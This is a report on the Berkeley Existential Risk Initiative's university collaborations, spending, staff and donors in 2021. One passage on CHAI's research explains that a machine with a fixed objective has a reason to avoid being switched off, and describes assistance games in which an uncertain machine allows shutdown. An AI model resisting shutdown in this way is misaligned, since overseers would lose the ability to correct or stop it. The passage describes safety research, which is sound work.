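# The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in 2021: University Collaborations, Funding and Role

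## What BERI did for university researchers, and how it came to do it

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that gives university researchers free administrative and operational help. It hires people, buys equipment and software, and handles paperwork for them, while donors cover the cost. The researchers work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Most of BERI's collaborations concern artificial intelligence. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, founded the charity in 2017. Despite its name, it is independent of the University of California, Berkeley.

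BERI's work starts from the complaint that a university research group can have money and still struggle to spend it. In *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a note on its first grant to BERI, the large US grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) gave its impression that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend flexibly on technical and administrative support. BERI put the point more strongly in a July 2023 call for applicants, offering services "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels".

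Most of the services are small. Sawyer Bernath, then BERI's executive director, gave examples in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?* (sawyer, 2022): hiring a graphic designer or copy editor, paying a monthly software subscription, paying a contractor in another country, buying from a supplier the university does not support, and hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice.

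Two cases from BERI's first months illustrate the trouble. Both involve the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley and BERI's first university collaborator, and are described in the proposal that BERI (2017) sent to Open Philanthropy. CHAI was holding its first conference at short notice and outside office hours, and university staff were not available to set it up, so BERI hired an event coordinator who could be there. The job of looking after CHAI's website had fallen to Smitha Milli, an incoming doctoral student. BERI lent CHAI a web developer while the group worked on hiring its own through the university. Milli reported that he usually finished requests the same day, faster than she had, and that she had more attention left for research.

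In one case the staff had finished work for the day, and in the other a hire was still going through. These were modest obstacles, and no rule was involved in either. The testimonials come from a request for money, so BERI had every reason to choose its happiest users. But they describe specific changes, such as a conference having someone to run it on site and a student no longer maintaining a website.

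Bernath considered whether existential risk researchers met more bureaucratic hurdles than those working on animal welfare or global poverty, and thought it unlikely. If that is right, an organization like BERI could serve almost any department, and the reason for serving existential risk researchers in particular has to be the value of their work. Peter Wildeford, replying to Bernath, also offered a practical reason. His rough impression was that within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do most good, work on the long-term future was much more likely to be done at universities than work on other causes. A charity that serves university groups would therefore find more of them in this field.

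### From a request to a contract

A research group might, for example, need an assistant for a month, starting in two days. Under the procedure in BERI's 2017 proposal, a researcher from the group discusses with BERI whether it can help. BERI's executive director, after consulting its advisors, judges the task on its impact and its "replaceability" (roughly, whether the help would arrive without BERI). If the task passes, BERI hires the assistant as a contractor or part-time employee and pays them to work for the research group. The university does not have to open a post or approve a contract, because it is not the employer.

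Purchases take fewer steps. BERI buys the item, or the researcher buys it and BERI reimburses the cost. In *BERI is Hiring*, elizabethcooper (2024), who had been BERI's deputy director for 18 months, wrote that she spent 35% of her time on direct support of university collaborations, which meant check-in calls, hiring rounds, payments, reimbursements and purchasing. About half of BERI's working time went to known deadlines, and the rest went to new requests from collaborators, new ideas and tasks that had piled up. Apart from the very small staff who run the charity, BERI's employees and contractors work inside the research groups. She was writing three years after 2021, but BERI was already offering the same help in 2017.

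BERI attributed its speed to being small. It could decide quickly on funding and staff, and it had few restrictions on what it could pay for. Its policy was to give a new contractor small projects, typically for two months, before offering work that needed a lot of training or attention. It expected to try a few people per role before finding a good one, and budgeted for that. A one-month assistant job fits easily into this system because it is shorter than the usual trial.

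The 2017 proposal also argued that because young academics advance by publishing, work that research needs but that produces no paper often goes undone, or a student does it and their career suffers somewhat. A contractor who hopes to work in industry can count the same work as an accomplishment. BERI therefore wanted to recruit four people for CHAI: a machine learning engineer to reproduce published results and turn theoretical algorithms into working code, a Python developer to resolve conflicts between software packages, a typesetter for papers, and an illustrator. With more money, it hoped to add office snacks, travel booking, ergonomic desks and nearly any other amenity a company might give its staff.

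The amenities served a second aim, morale. BERI hoped that some researchers would stop feeling like typical academics and would feel that the people around them believed in their work. Morale is harder to assess than practical help such as repairing a website. BERI planned to record the requests it received, its reasons for accepting or refusing them, the hours its contractors worked and how satisfied researchers were, and to share those records confidentially with funders. It regarded satisfied collaborators as a useful proxy for success, insofar as it trusted its choice of collaborators. That condition matters because people tend to like free help, and their satisfaction is weak evidence that research on existential risk went any faster.

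### How the service differs from a grant and from fiscal sponsorship

Under its usual service, BERI keeps the money, signs the contracts and pays the suppliers itself, instead of giving the researcher a grant to spend. This spares the researcher the administration as well as the expense.

BERI understood the difference because for a time it did both. In June 2018 it announced "Project Grants", which it described as funding for individuals who would need less oversight than a typical contractor. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 a year for full-time work, including at most $150,000 in salary, and could spend the money on a book, a conference or a reading group for science students. A committee of at least three people, some from outside BERI, ranked the applications for funding from a $750,000 budget. Grantees had to finish the project or report why they had not, and BERI could ask for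 the money back if it saw neither a strong effort nor a useful lesson.

Under the announced terms, a grantee could ask BERI to hold back part of the award and spend it on the project's behalf, for instance by paying contractors. For that part of the money, the grantee got much the same service as CHAI.

Fiscal sponsorship is different again, though it is easy to confuse with what BERI did. *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQs*, by the US nonprofit TSNE, defines a fiscal sponsor as the "legal and financial umbrella" for a project that has no charitable status of its own. The project can then accept donations that only a registered charity may receive. According to Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship*, in its fullest form of sponsorship Educopia takes legal responsibility for the project, its employees and its activities, and charges new projects 15% of their revenue. In a lighter form, for which it charges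 10%, it receives donations earmarked for a project and grants them onward.

CHAI did not need that kind of umbrella organization because it was already legally part of its university. BERI was responsible for its own hires and purchases, and it did not charge the researchers.

Some of the money that passed through BERI looked like sponsorship, in that a donor chose the recipient and BERI passed the money on. In 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $450,000, through BERI, to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group on AI policy. The group planned to use it for visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher, according to the grant note reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Fiscal sponsorship later became a recognised part of BERI's work. In an advertisement for a new deputy, elizabethcooper, by then executive director, listed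 it separately from direct support of collaborations.

### From the founding to the open call of May 2020

BERI's original purpose was to provide services to university researchers. Critch asked the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of donors in the effective altruism movement, for $50,000 to start the charity. In the fund's *March 2017* (2017), its manager wrote that a nonprofit outside any university was attractive because it could help several institutions and move faster than any of them. The fund gave all the money it had available, $14,838, and two other sources provided the rest of the $50,000. The manager knew Critch, believed he could make the idea work, and planned to check a year or two later how helpful it had been.

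BERI had incorporated that February. It began with Critch as a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. Critch was also a full-time researcher and wanted to spend at most one day a week on management. BERI asked Open Philanthropy for $162,490 to run its core operations for a year and a half and $241,400 to hire contractors for CHAI. Open Philanthropy recommended the full $403,890 in July 2017. About 40% of the money was for the small staff who would find, hire and oversee the contractors. Open Philanthropy valued BERI for the help it could give CHAI, and thought it plausible that other academic institutions would benefit later.

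BERI began making grants in September 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, starting with $100,000 each for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies. In December, Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who made his fortune as an engineer at Skype, gave the program about $5 million, roughly twelve times the Open Philanthropy grant. In January 2018, BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, to help it buy a permanent venue. That award was nearly twice what BERI had sought for its own staff and all its CHAI contractors over 18 months.

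BERI soon took on other projects. In December 2017 it announced an experimental program of computing grants. The BERI Support Fund, a separate body meant to add oversight of grantmaking, followed in January 2018, and in April BERI announced a community initiative for people in the San Francisco Bay Area concerned with existential risk. By the time of the Project Grants that June, BERI's handful of staff were judging applications from individuals, funding other charities and supplying CHAI with contractors.

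These jobs call for different skills. Grantmaking means judging which organisations deserve money, and much of the work ends when the money goes out. A service like the one for CHAI needs somebody to answer messages and run payroll every week. The grants program also depended heavily on one donor, who could give elsewhere without affecting the contractors at CHAI.

In August 2019, *BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking* (Griffes, 2019) circulated BERI's notice that one or more separate teams would take over its role in Tallinn's grants to other charities. Critch would oversee the handover and would probably go on advising Tallinn. BERI kept the individual grants that belonged to particular collaborations, and left open whether it would again seek Tallinn's money for an open competition among individuals, as it had in autumn 2018. Most of the organisational grantmaking went to the Survival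 and Flourishing Fund, which Critch set up with Tallinn's support. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it started with about $2 million from BERI's grants program. BERI later discontinued its grants program, its Support Fund and its Bay Area initiative.

The work with CHAI grew over the same period. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists $250,000 in January 2019 for BERI to hire machine learning engineers. Open Philanthropy had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. It then recommended $705,000 over two years to continue the collaboration, including a year of support for researchers whom BERI had hired. Longterm Wiki dates that award to November 2019, three months after the handover notice. With the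 2017 grant, the two awards brought the total for CHAI's needs and the staff who served them to about $1.36 million. The CHAI collaboration was still well funded after BERI lost its other large program, but BERI's service still depended on a single research group.

In January 2020 (the date in Good Ventures' records), Open Philanthropy recommended $150,000 in general support to help BERI establish new collaborations. The grant was small compared with the CHAI awards, but BERI could use it to look for new groups to serve.

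BERI changed leaders at about the same time. The EA Forum topic page *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates Bernath's leadership of the charity from 2020 and cites a BERI notice of board and staff changes from that February. The profile *Sawyer Bernath* on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation whose board includes Bernath, gives 2019 as the first year as executive director. Either date is close to the end of the Tallinn grantmaking. Critch, who had wanted from the outset to spend no more than a day a week on management, stayed on as a volunteer and is now BERI's president.

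On 6 May 2020 Bernath posted BERI's first open call for collaborators. Until then, groups had reached BERI mostly through people it already knew. BERI invited any university-affiliated group or individual researcher working on the long-term future to apply for free services. An application covered the whole relationship, so BERI now exercised much of its judgement when choosing collaborators instead of when considering each task. BERI said it had provided more than $1 million in support since 2017 to groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge. The call went out in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, and BERI offered to help researchers try new ways of working.

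## The groups BERI supported in 2021 and the start of trial collaborations

On 29 April 2021, a year after its first open call, BERI again invited university-affiliated research groups and individual researchers to apply for its free services by 20 June. Their work had to be on what BERI called "long-termist projects", those concerned with how humanity fares over the very long run. BERI offered its usual services, along with food and an Uber account for travel.

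BERI said it had provided more than $2 million in support since 2017 to groups at UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge "and elsewhere". In May 2020 it had named only those three universities. The addition of "and elsewhere" suggests that BERI had since found at least one new partner. Finding new partners was the purpose of its 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy.

By January 2022 BERI had 14 university collaborations. That month it surveyed 58 people, including at least one from each collaboration. It had helped 47 of them during 2021, an average of more than three per collaboration, so it was not mainly serving lone academics.

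### Admission on trial

BERI eventually admitted new groups provisionally, as "trial collaborators". Its April 2021 call promised free services to "winning applicants" and did not use the term. The next call, posted on 17 May 2022, had almost the same wording. The term appeared in the title of the 14 July 2023 call, *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*. The organization's tax filing for 2023 also reported on its "main" university collaborations under a separate heading, which suggests that BERI was by then sorting its partners into two tiers.

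It is unclear on what terms the successful applicants of 2021 joined. In none of the three calls did BERI set a length for a trial or explain how a group could move from a trial to a standing collaboration. The selection criteria were also brief. BERI asked for work on long-termist projects in 2021 and 2022, and for research that "aligns with BERI's mission" in 2023. Trial collaborators in 2023 were eligible for the same kinds of help that BERI had offered in 2021, including software and the hiring of experts.

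BERI did not explain the trial stage in its calls for applications, but some reasons are obvious. It already gave each contractor a small project before a large one. A research group is harder to judge in advance than a contractor, because an application shows what the group studies but much less about what it will ask for over the following year. The service is also free, so applicants have little reason to hold back, and BERI has to learn from experience which of them use the help well.

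A trial also makes it easier to end a collaboration. An assistant hired through BERI could lose their job if the collaboration ends, so it is simpler to decide early whether it will last. The drawback is that researchers may hesitate to plan a year-long hire when BERI has not yet committed to working with them.

The intake later grew into a regular program. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $70,000 to enlarge its 2024 "cohort" of university collaborators. BERI (2024) reported taking on twice as many new collaborators in 2023 as in any previous year, so it took on at most half as many in 2021 as in 2023.

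### The collaborators of 2021

BERI's survey gives the number of collaborations without naming them. Five can be identified from other records, and a sixth is probable.

Three of the five groups were well established. BERI's *Mission* (2021) names them as CHAI at UC Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. These groups are at the three universities in BERI's May 2020 call.

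CHAI was BERI's oldest partner, and the two-year grant that Open Philanthropy had recommended in November 2019 could fund the collaboration through most of 2021. Stuart Russell, CHAI's faculty director, described the group's research in *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022). Engineers usually give an AI system a fixed objective to pursue. Social media systems, for example, choose what people see to maximize "engagement", and Russell argued that this has driven a movement towards extremes.

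CHAI's alternative is a machine that aims to help people bring about the future they prefer, starts out unsure what that future is, and learns about it from what they do. This uncertainty might matter when people want to switch the machine off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it would then fail at its task. If the machine is instead unsure what people want, it can treat a person reaching for the off switch as evidence that it is about to do something they would dislike. CHAI's researchers studied this in a simple model with one person and one robot, which they called an assistance game, and showed that a machine solving the game allows people to switch it off.

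At the time of Russell's report, CHAI had nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and a staff of five. Its researchers published 54 papers between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. With so few staff for so many researchers, CHAI had good reason to keep using outside help.

In July 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a $70,000 grant to BERI for the MineRL BASALT competition, a project close to CHAI's subject. Entrants had to build AI systems that learn from human feedback inside the video game Minecraft. Russell co-wrote the paper that introduced the competition. Open Philanthropy hoped the competition would draw more researchers to the problem of learning from people efficiently and in complex environments.

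The groups BERI supported in 2021 worked on more than AI. FHI, which closed in 2024, studied large questions about humanity's future, including the governance of AI and the risk of engineered pandemics. CSER's subjects were more varied, and between May and September 2021 they included government monitoring of AI development, AI benchmarks, the relationship between COVID-19 and conflict, the collapse of states, and population ethics. CSER also produced five policy reports in those months, including contributions to *FutureProof*, a report on the United Kingdom's resilience to extreme risks.

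The other two collaborations were newer. One was with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which ran a summer research fellowship for students. SERI already had links to BERI's older partners. CSER took part in events with it, and Russell gave a keynote at its first conference.

The other was at Teesside University in the north of England. The university lists the project as *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*. It ran from 13 January to 17 December 2021 to "explore research in Existential Risks of AI". The fixed term of 11 months looks like a trial, although the university did not call it one. The name also suggests money set aside for the collaborator, but Teesside gave no amount. BERI was supporting a single project here, whereas its older partners were whole research centers.

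Neither the Teesside project nor the SERI collaboration came through the April 2021 call. The Teesside project started three months before that call and may have come through the May 2020 one. SERI's funders were already paying BERI for the collaboration in spring 2021.

MIT may have joined later, since BERI first named it in the call of May 2022. Two former CHAI students became assistant professors in July 2021, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, and BERI listed groups at both universities in its filing for 2023. Former students may have brought the habit of working with BERI to their new jobs, but the timing alone does not establish this.

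### The Stanford summer fellowship

The SERI fellowship was one program that BERI supported but did not run. SERI aimed to match promising students with mentors who worked on reducing existential risk. The program needed money for stipends because students who spent the summer on research gave up the chance of a paid job.

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $210,000 to BERI to provide stipends for the 2021 fellowship. SERI set the program's purpose, and BERI held the funds for paying the fellows. Good Ventures lists the award date as May 2021, but Open Philanthropy later referred to its "March 2021 support" for the program.

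Open Philanthropy had also supported SERI itself in January 2021, so it could evidently fund the Stanford group without BERI. It gave no reason for sending the stipends through BERI, but a likely one is convenience. Fellows are numerous, stay for a few weeks and may come from other universities, and a small charity can probably pay them with less paperwork than a university payroll office.

A second grant supported the collaboration more broadly. According to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*, Jaan Tallinn gave about $333,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's first round of 2021, with BERI as the receiving charity. The wiki dates the grant to January 2021, but it also uses January or July for other grants in the fund's half-yearly rounds, so the month may only indicate the first half of the year.

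Open Philanthropy's grant was for stipends, while Tallinn's was general support, which BERI could presumably spend on anything the collaboration needed, such as staff, events or software. Together, the two grants came to about $543,000, more than Open Philanthropy's first grant to BERI.

The collaboration continued after the summer. In June 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $400,000 for that year's fellowship, nearly twice the earlier stipend grant. It also recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for BERI's work with SERI on the ML Alignment Theory Scholars program (MATS). In MATS, mentors supervised students for two months of research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

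MATS grew out of a collaboration that began with BERI helping a Stanford student program. By 2023 MATS lasted ten weeks, its two co-directors were BERI employees, and it was BERI's largest activity. BERI reported spending about $3.7 million on it that year, more than half of the charity's total spending.

### AI safety standards at Berkeley

The sixth collaboration was probably with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research center at UC Berkeley. Open Philanthropy recommended $300,000 to BERI for the development and implementation of AI safety standards that might reduce risks from advanced AI, and made a separate grant to the center for related work. A standard is an agreed set of practices that a company can adopt and that a customer or regulator can ask it to meet.

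The grant most likely dates from July 2021. When Open Philanthropy later recommended another $210,000 to BERI for the same purpose, it said the new grant followed its "July 2021 support". The phrase could also refer to the grant for the Minecraft competition that month, but that grant was unrelated to standards.

As with SERI, Open Philanthropy divided its support between a university group and BERI. BERI's share for SERI paid for fellows' stipends, which it only had to administer, but this time its share paid for developing standards, which is research and policy work. BERI probably had to employ someone to do it. In its filing for 2022, it listed a full-time senior policy analyst, Anthony Barrett, whose role would fit this project.

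Hiring specialists, which BERI had already done for CHAI, gave it a role beyond handling researchers' paperwork.

### How much support BERI had provided

In each of its open calls BERI gave a running total of its administrative and operational support since 2017.

| Date of call | Support since 2017 | Universities named |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May 2020 | Over $1 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge |
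| 29 April 2021 | Over $2 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Cambridge "and elsewhere" |
| 17 May 2022 | Over $4 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and elsewhere" |
| 14 July 2023 | Over $6 million | UC Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and more" |

The universities in the table are examples, so a missing name does not mean that a collaboration had ended. Cambridge dropped off the list in 2022, but BERI still listed it as a collaborator in its tax filing for 2023.

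The totals in the calls are rounded lower bounds, so subtracting one from the next does not give a year's spending. If BERI rounded down to the nearest million, the true total was between $2 million and $3 million in April 2021 and between $4 million and $5 million in May 2022. The increase over those 12 and a half months could therefore have been anywhere from just over $1 million to just under $3 million. BERI's total spending in calendar year 2021, about $2.4 million, falls within that range, so the totals are too imprecise to determine what share of the year's budget went to university groups.

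BERI's tax filings show total spending of about $10.8 million from 2017 to the end of 2020. In April 2021, BERI counted only a little over $2 million as support for university groups, or at most $3 million on the same assumption about rounding. Most of the difference is probably BERI's earlier grantmaking.

BERI did not define "administrative and operational support" in the calls. For a collaboration like the one with SERI, it may have counted stipends, since it held that money for a university program, or only the cost of its services. If BERI counted the two 2021 SERI grants and had spent them by May 2022, they would account for about $543,000 of the increase between the two calls.

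## Funding, spending and staff in 2021

BERI spent $1,834,579 on its university collaborations in 2021, about 75% of its total spending of $2,449,349. It reported both figures in its Form 990, the annual return that US charities file with the IRS. Siviq, a website that publishes nonprofits' tax data, has a copy.

Total spending fell by 13% from 2020, while revenue rose by 43% to $2,796,484. BERI took in $347,135 more than it spent, its first surplus since 2017. Its assets had shrunk from $7.7 million to $2.1 million over the previous three years, according to Siviq's record of BERI's finances. Donations made up 99.8% of revenue in 2021. BERI provides its services for free and reported no income from them.

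### The last of the grants program

Much of BERI's spending outside the collaborations was a single payment of $531,227 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity in Calabasas, California. The money was for "regranting", meaning that the charity would pass it on to others working to reduce existential risk. This was a remnant of the grants program that BERI had begun to hand over in 2019. BERI gave the payment's purpose as "Survival and Flourishing", which suggests a connection with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the program's main successor, although the fund keeps its own account at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

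The payment was more than a fifth of BERI's spending for the year but took very little work. Apart from the grant, the program cost BERI $736. BERI was also still administering three of the individual Project Grants it had awarded in 2018. It closed the program in 2022 and gave the remaining money to another organization. Intellispect, another site that publishes charities' returns, lists a further $20,996 to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs that year, probably the remainder.

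The program's decline could explain why BERI's total spending fell while it took on more research groups. BERI's 2021 return includes the previous year's figures, which can be used to check this explanation.

| Type of spending | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | $1,555,319 | $605,082 | −$950,237 |
| Pay and benefits | $425,328 | $523,044 | +$97,716 |
| Everything else | $823,869 | $1,321,223 | +$497,354 |
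| Total | $2,804,516 | $2,449,349 | −$355,167 |

Grants fell by far more than total spending did. All other spending rose by 48%, so BERI's own activity grew even though total spending fell.

The grants in the table include some for university collaborators, which came to $73,855 in 2021. The 2020 amount is unknown, but it could include the $450,000 that Open Philanthropy sent through BERI to the Centre for the Governance of AI, if BERI passed that on as a grant the same year. Even without that sum, grants would have fallen by about $500,000, more than the fall in total spending. The end of the old program is the most likely explanation.

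### Contractors at home and abroad

BERI spent $1,072,313 on outside services in 2021, excluding accounting and legal fees. This was twice what it spent on pay and benefits, and BERI classed all of it as program spending. Most of the money presumably went to contractors working for the research groups.

Only one contractor, a researcher who earned $160,885, received more than $100,000. BERI paid out the other $911,000 or so in smaller amounts. It filed 67 information returns, the forms US organizations use to report payments to freelancers and certain other recipients.

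BERI also had 100 people, including contractors, working for it outside the United States. Europe had 77 of them, and BERI had long-standing partners there at Oxford and Cambridge. Another 11 were in East Asia and the Pacific, and six were in South Asia. BERI had no foreign offices. Its program work abroad cost $531,614, equal to about 29% of its spending on collaborations. That averages about $5,300 per person, which fits the short jobs BERI was set up to arrange.

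The other costs were small by comparison. BERI spent $56,696 on information technology, $45,250 on honoraria, $44,331 on travel and $2,576 on premises. Travel cost seven times as much in 2022, and the pandemic probably contributed to the low figure in 2021.

### Thirteen employees and one administrator

BERI reported 13 employees for 2021. The form counts everyone on the payroll at any point in the year, including part-time staff, so BERI may have had fewer employees at any one time.

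The return lists two people as working 40 hours a week. Bernath, the executive director, had pay and benefits of $102,723, and a machine learning research engineer received $111,314. That left roughly $250,000 in wages for the other 11 employees, or about $23,000 each, so most of them must have worked part-time or for only part of the year.

The engineer probably worked with CHAI, since Open Philanthropy had paid for such hires in 2019.

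In November 2021 Bernath, posting as sawyer, advertised for another full-time engineer, this time to work with another of BERI's collaborators, the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The engineer would write a software library for "Seldonian" algorithms, which let users set limits on a system's undesirable behavior and aim to stay within them with high probability. A Long-Term Future Fund grant for the project gave BERI enough money for at least a year. When a reader asked how useful the work would be for AI safety, Bernath knew of no public discussion of the question, but suggested that the fund's decision to fund the work might count as evidence.

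Neither engineering job involved running BERI. In January 2024 BERI wrote that its full-time core staff had grown during 2023 from "a solo effort to a team of two". The deputy director it advertised for in July 2022 was to be its first core hire in three years, and everyone it had hired in between worked inside a research group. Bernath was therefore the only full-time member of the core staff in 2021. Consistent with this, BERI assigned only $11,826 in wages to management apart from the director's pay.

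One administrator was responsible for 14 collaborations and a payroll that included people on several continents. This kept costs down, but the administrator's resignation or long illness could have disrupted the service for every group at once.

BERI classified only 3.3% of its spending as management and fundraising. This share is hard to interpret because BERI's main service is administration, though donors often take a low share as a sign of efficiency. BERI counted Bernath's work for a research group as program spending, and on that basis assigned two-thirds of the director's pay to programs.

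The board had three voting members. Critch, the president and chair, worked about an hour a week. Bernath, the secretary, was the only director who received a salary. The return lists two treasurers, Eric Rogstad and Jess Riedel, who each worked half an hour a week. Riedel probably replaced Rogstad during the year, since only Riedel appears in the 2022 return.

Because the board was so small, its members' other roles matter. Critch founded the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of BERI's main sources of money, and was a researcher at CHAI, BERI's oldest beneficiary. As safeguards, BERI's directors signed a conflict-of-interest statement every year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves its recommendations to a changing group of independent assessors. BERI was less formal about executive pay, answering "no" to the form's question about whether it set the director's pay through independent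 approval, comparison with similar jobs and a written record.

### Who gave the money

The public version of the return omits donors' names. BERI's *Transparency* page explains that the charity identifies donors only with their permission. Its funders, however, have to report their own grants, and Grantable, a fundraising website, has collected those records. Four organizations reported giving to BERI in 2021:

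- Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away: $1,596,000
- the Silicon Valley Community Foundation: $703,000
- Vanguard Charitable: $25,000
- Network for Good: $15,578

Together these gifts equal 84% of the donations BERI reported. But all four organizations handle money for other people, so readers can learn little from their names about who chose to support BERI.

The Founders Pledge money almost certainly came from Jaan Tallinn. His awards to BERI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund from the second half of 2020 to the end of 2021 total exactly the same amount. The 2020 totals also match, at $20,000 each. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, supported several of the same collaborations.

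| Purpose | Funding round | Tallinn | McCaleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| General support of BERI | Second half of 2020 | $247,000 | – |
| FHI collaboration | First half of 2021 | $478,000 | $17,000 |
| SERI collaboration | First half of 2021 | $333,000 | $14,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | First half of 2021 | $253,000 | $17,000 |
| CSER collaboration | First half of 2021 | $37,000 | – |
| CHAI collaboration | Second half of 2021 | $248,000 | $250,000 |
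| Total | | $1,596,000 | $298,000 |

Tallinn supplied about 57% of BERI's donations in 2021. BERI no longer made grants on his behalf, but it still depended heavily on his funding.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's payment is harder to trace, but some of it was probably for grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures does not appear under its own name in BERI's funding records until 2024, so its earlier payments for those grants must have reached BERI another way. Open Philanthropy recommended $580,000 to BERI in 2021 for the Stanford stipends, the Minecraft competition and AI safety standards, the last of which accounted for $300,000. McCaleb's awards bring the total to $878,000. This is more than the community foundation paid BERI that year, so at least some of the money came through a different intermediary or arrived in a different year.

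These sums are separate from the much larger totals that BERI reported in July 2022, which cover more than five years. According to the EA Forum topic page on BERI, Tallinn had given more than $7 million by then, Open Philanthropy more than $3.3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund more than $1.6 million, the Future Fund $100,000 and other donors about $5 million. Tallinn's share includes the gift of about $5 million in December 2017, most of which BERI had long since spent. The list understates Tallinn's contribution, because much of the money listed under the Survival and Flourishing Fund was also his.

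### Money BERI could not spend on itself

Nearly all the large gifts of 2021 were for particular collaborations. A charity can spend such "restricted" money only on the purpose the donor named. A grant for the Oxford collaboration, for example, could pay for an assistant in Oxford but not for a new group at another university.

BERI's restricted funds grew from $1,126,796 to $1,900,588 during the year. Its unrestricted funds, which it could use for anything within its mission, fell from $877,719 to $472,118 despite the year's surplus. By December, 80% of its net assets were restricted, up from 56% in January.

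Even Tallinn's $247,000 of general support may have been for a specific purpose. Founders Pledge listed six purposes for its payments, and five of them correspond to the five collaborations and groups in the table. The sixth, a "machine learning research engineer program", could only match the general support award. Open Philanthropy probably gave no general support in 2021 either, since it described a later $100,000 general support grant as following its January 2020 support. The only 2021 gifts that funders recorded as having no specific purpose were from Vanguard Charitable and Network for Good, and they totaled about $40,600.

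BERI's core costs were much higher than that, at roughly $180,000 for the director's pay, management, fundraising and shared expenses. BERI could cover some of this from restricted grants where donors allowed it to charge the director's time to those grants. Without that money, the $472,118 in reserve would have covered the core costs for about two and a half years.

But unrestricted funds had just fallen by $405,601 in a single year, more than twice the core costs, so BERI was also using them for something else. It may have used them for the payment to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, which alone would account for the whole fall if BERI had held the old grantmaking money as unrestricted funds. In that case, the reserve for running costs would have been stronger than it appears on the balance sheet. Or BERI may have been paying for research groups that did not yet have their own donor.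 New collaborators were likely to lack one, so unrestricted money was important to BERI's expansion as well as its payroll. The reserve recovered to $724,671 by the end of 2022.

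## How BERI described its role, and what its collaborators reported

BERI's mission is to "improve human civilization's long-term prospects for survival and flourishing". Its daily work was mostly hiring assistants, paying contractors and buying software. On an older version of its homepage, BERI linked this work to its mission through a short chain of claims.

Important research on existential risk takes place at universities, where administration slows some of it and blocks some altogether. A charity outside the university can do the administrative tasks faster because it does not have to follow the university's procedures. A charity that serves many groups will also notice the problems they share and can solve them for all of them.

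The claim about shared problems was the most ambitious. BERI saw its collaborators as part of an "x-risk ecosystem" of think tanks, nonprofits, individual researchers, philanthropists and others, and hoped to add "another vector of coordination" to it. "X-risk ecosystem" also appears in a summary of BERI's 2021 mission statement, so the idea was current that year.

BERI gave no example of such coordination. The simplest kind would be to reuse what it learned from one group to help another. Once BERI had worked out how to pay a contractor in India for one group, it could immediately do the same for the next, without the groups talking to each other. Coordinating the research itself, for instance by agreeing who studies what, would require the groups to share their plans, which BERI's usual service did not involve.

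BERI also hoped to provide flexible funding for the "most important and neglected projects" in the field. It had limited room to do so, because by the end of 2021 donors had restricted 80% of its net assets to particular purposes. BERI could look for neglected work mainly when it chose new collaborators.

### Whether other causes needed a BERI

In February 2022 Bernath, posting as sawyer, asked readers whether researchers working on animal welfare or global poverty would benefit from the same service. The case for it would be weaker if universities did less of the high-impact work in those fields. Bernath knew much less about those fields than about existential risk.

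Wildeford thought the difference was real. In other causes, he wrote, a university program was typically one or two professors in a department, or a large program that only partly shared effective altruism's priorities. He could not think of an equivalent to FHI or the Global Priorities Institute, another research center at Oxford. He also doubted that the smaller efforts had enough organization and authority within their universities to take on big contracts. He invited readers to correct him.

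Bernath replied that a charity like BERI did not have to serve only big groups. BERI already helped some individual professors, which Bernath believed had done some good. Another reader, Aaron Gertler, suggested asking J-PAL, a research network on global poverty that works with hundreds of development researchers. Gertler thought J-PAL provided some support of its own, but that much of it differed from BERI's.

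The J-PAL example suggests that universities have plenty of poverty researchers. Wildeford's point is therefore more about how much research effective altruist donors would choose to fund than about where it happens.

A professor in any field can benefit from a faster contract, so BERI's argument does not depend on existential risk research being unusually concentrated in universities. But concentration does affect the cost per collaboration. BERI's core costs in 2021 were roughly $180,000, or about $13,000 for each of its 14 collaborations. With the same core costs and only three groups, it would have spent $60,000 on each, and donors might have done better to give each group a part-time administrator.

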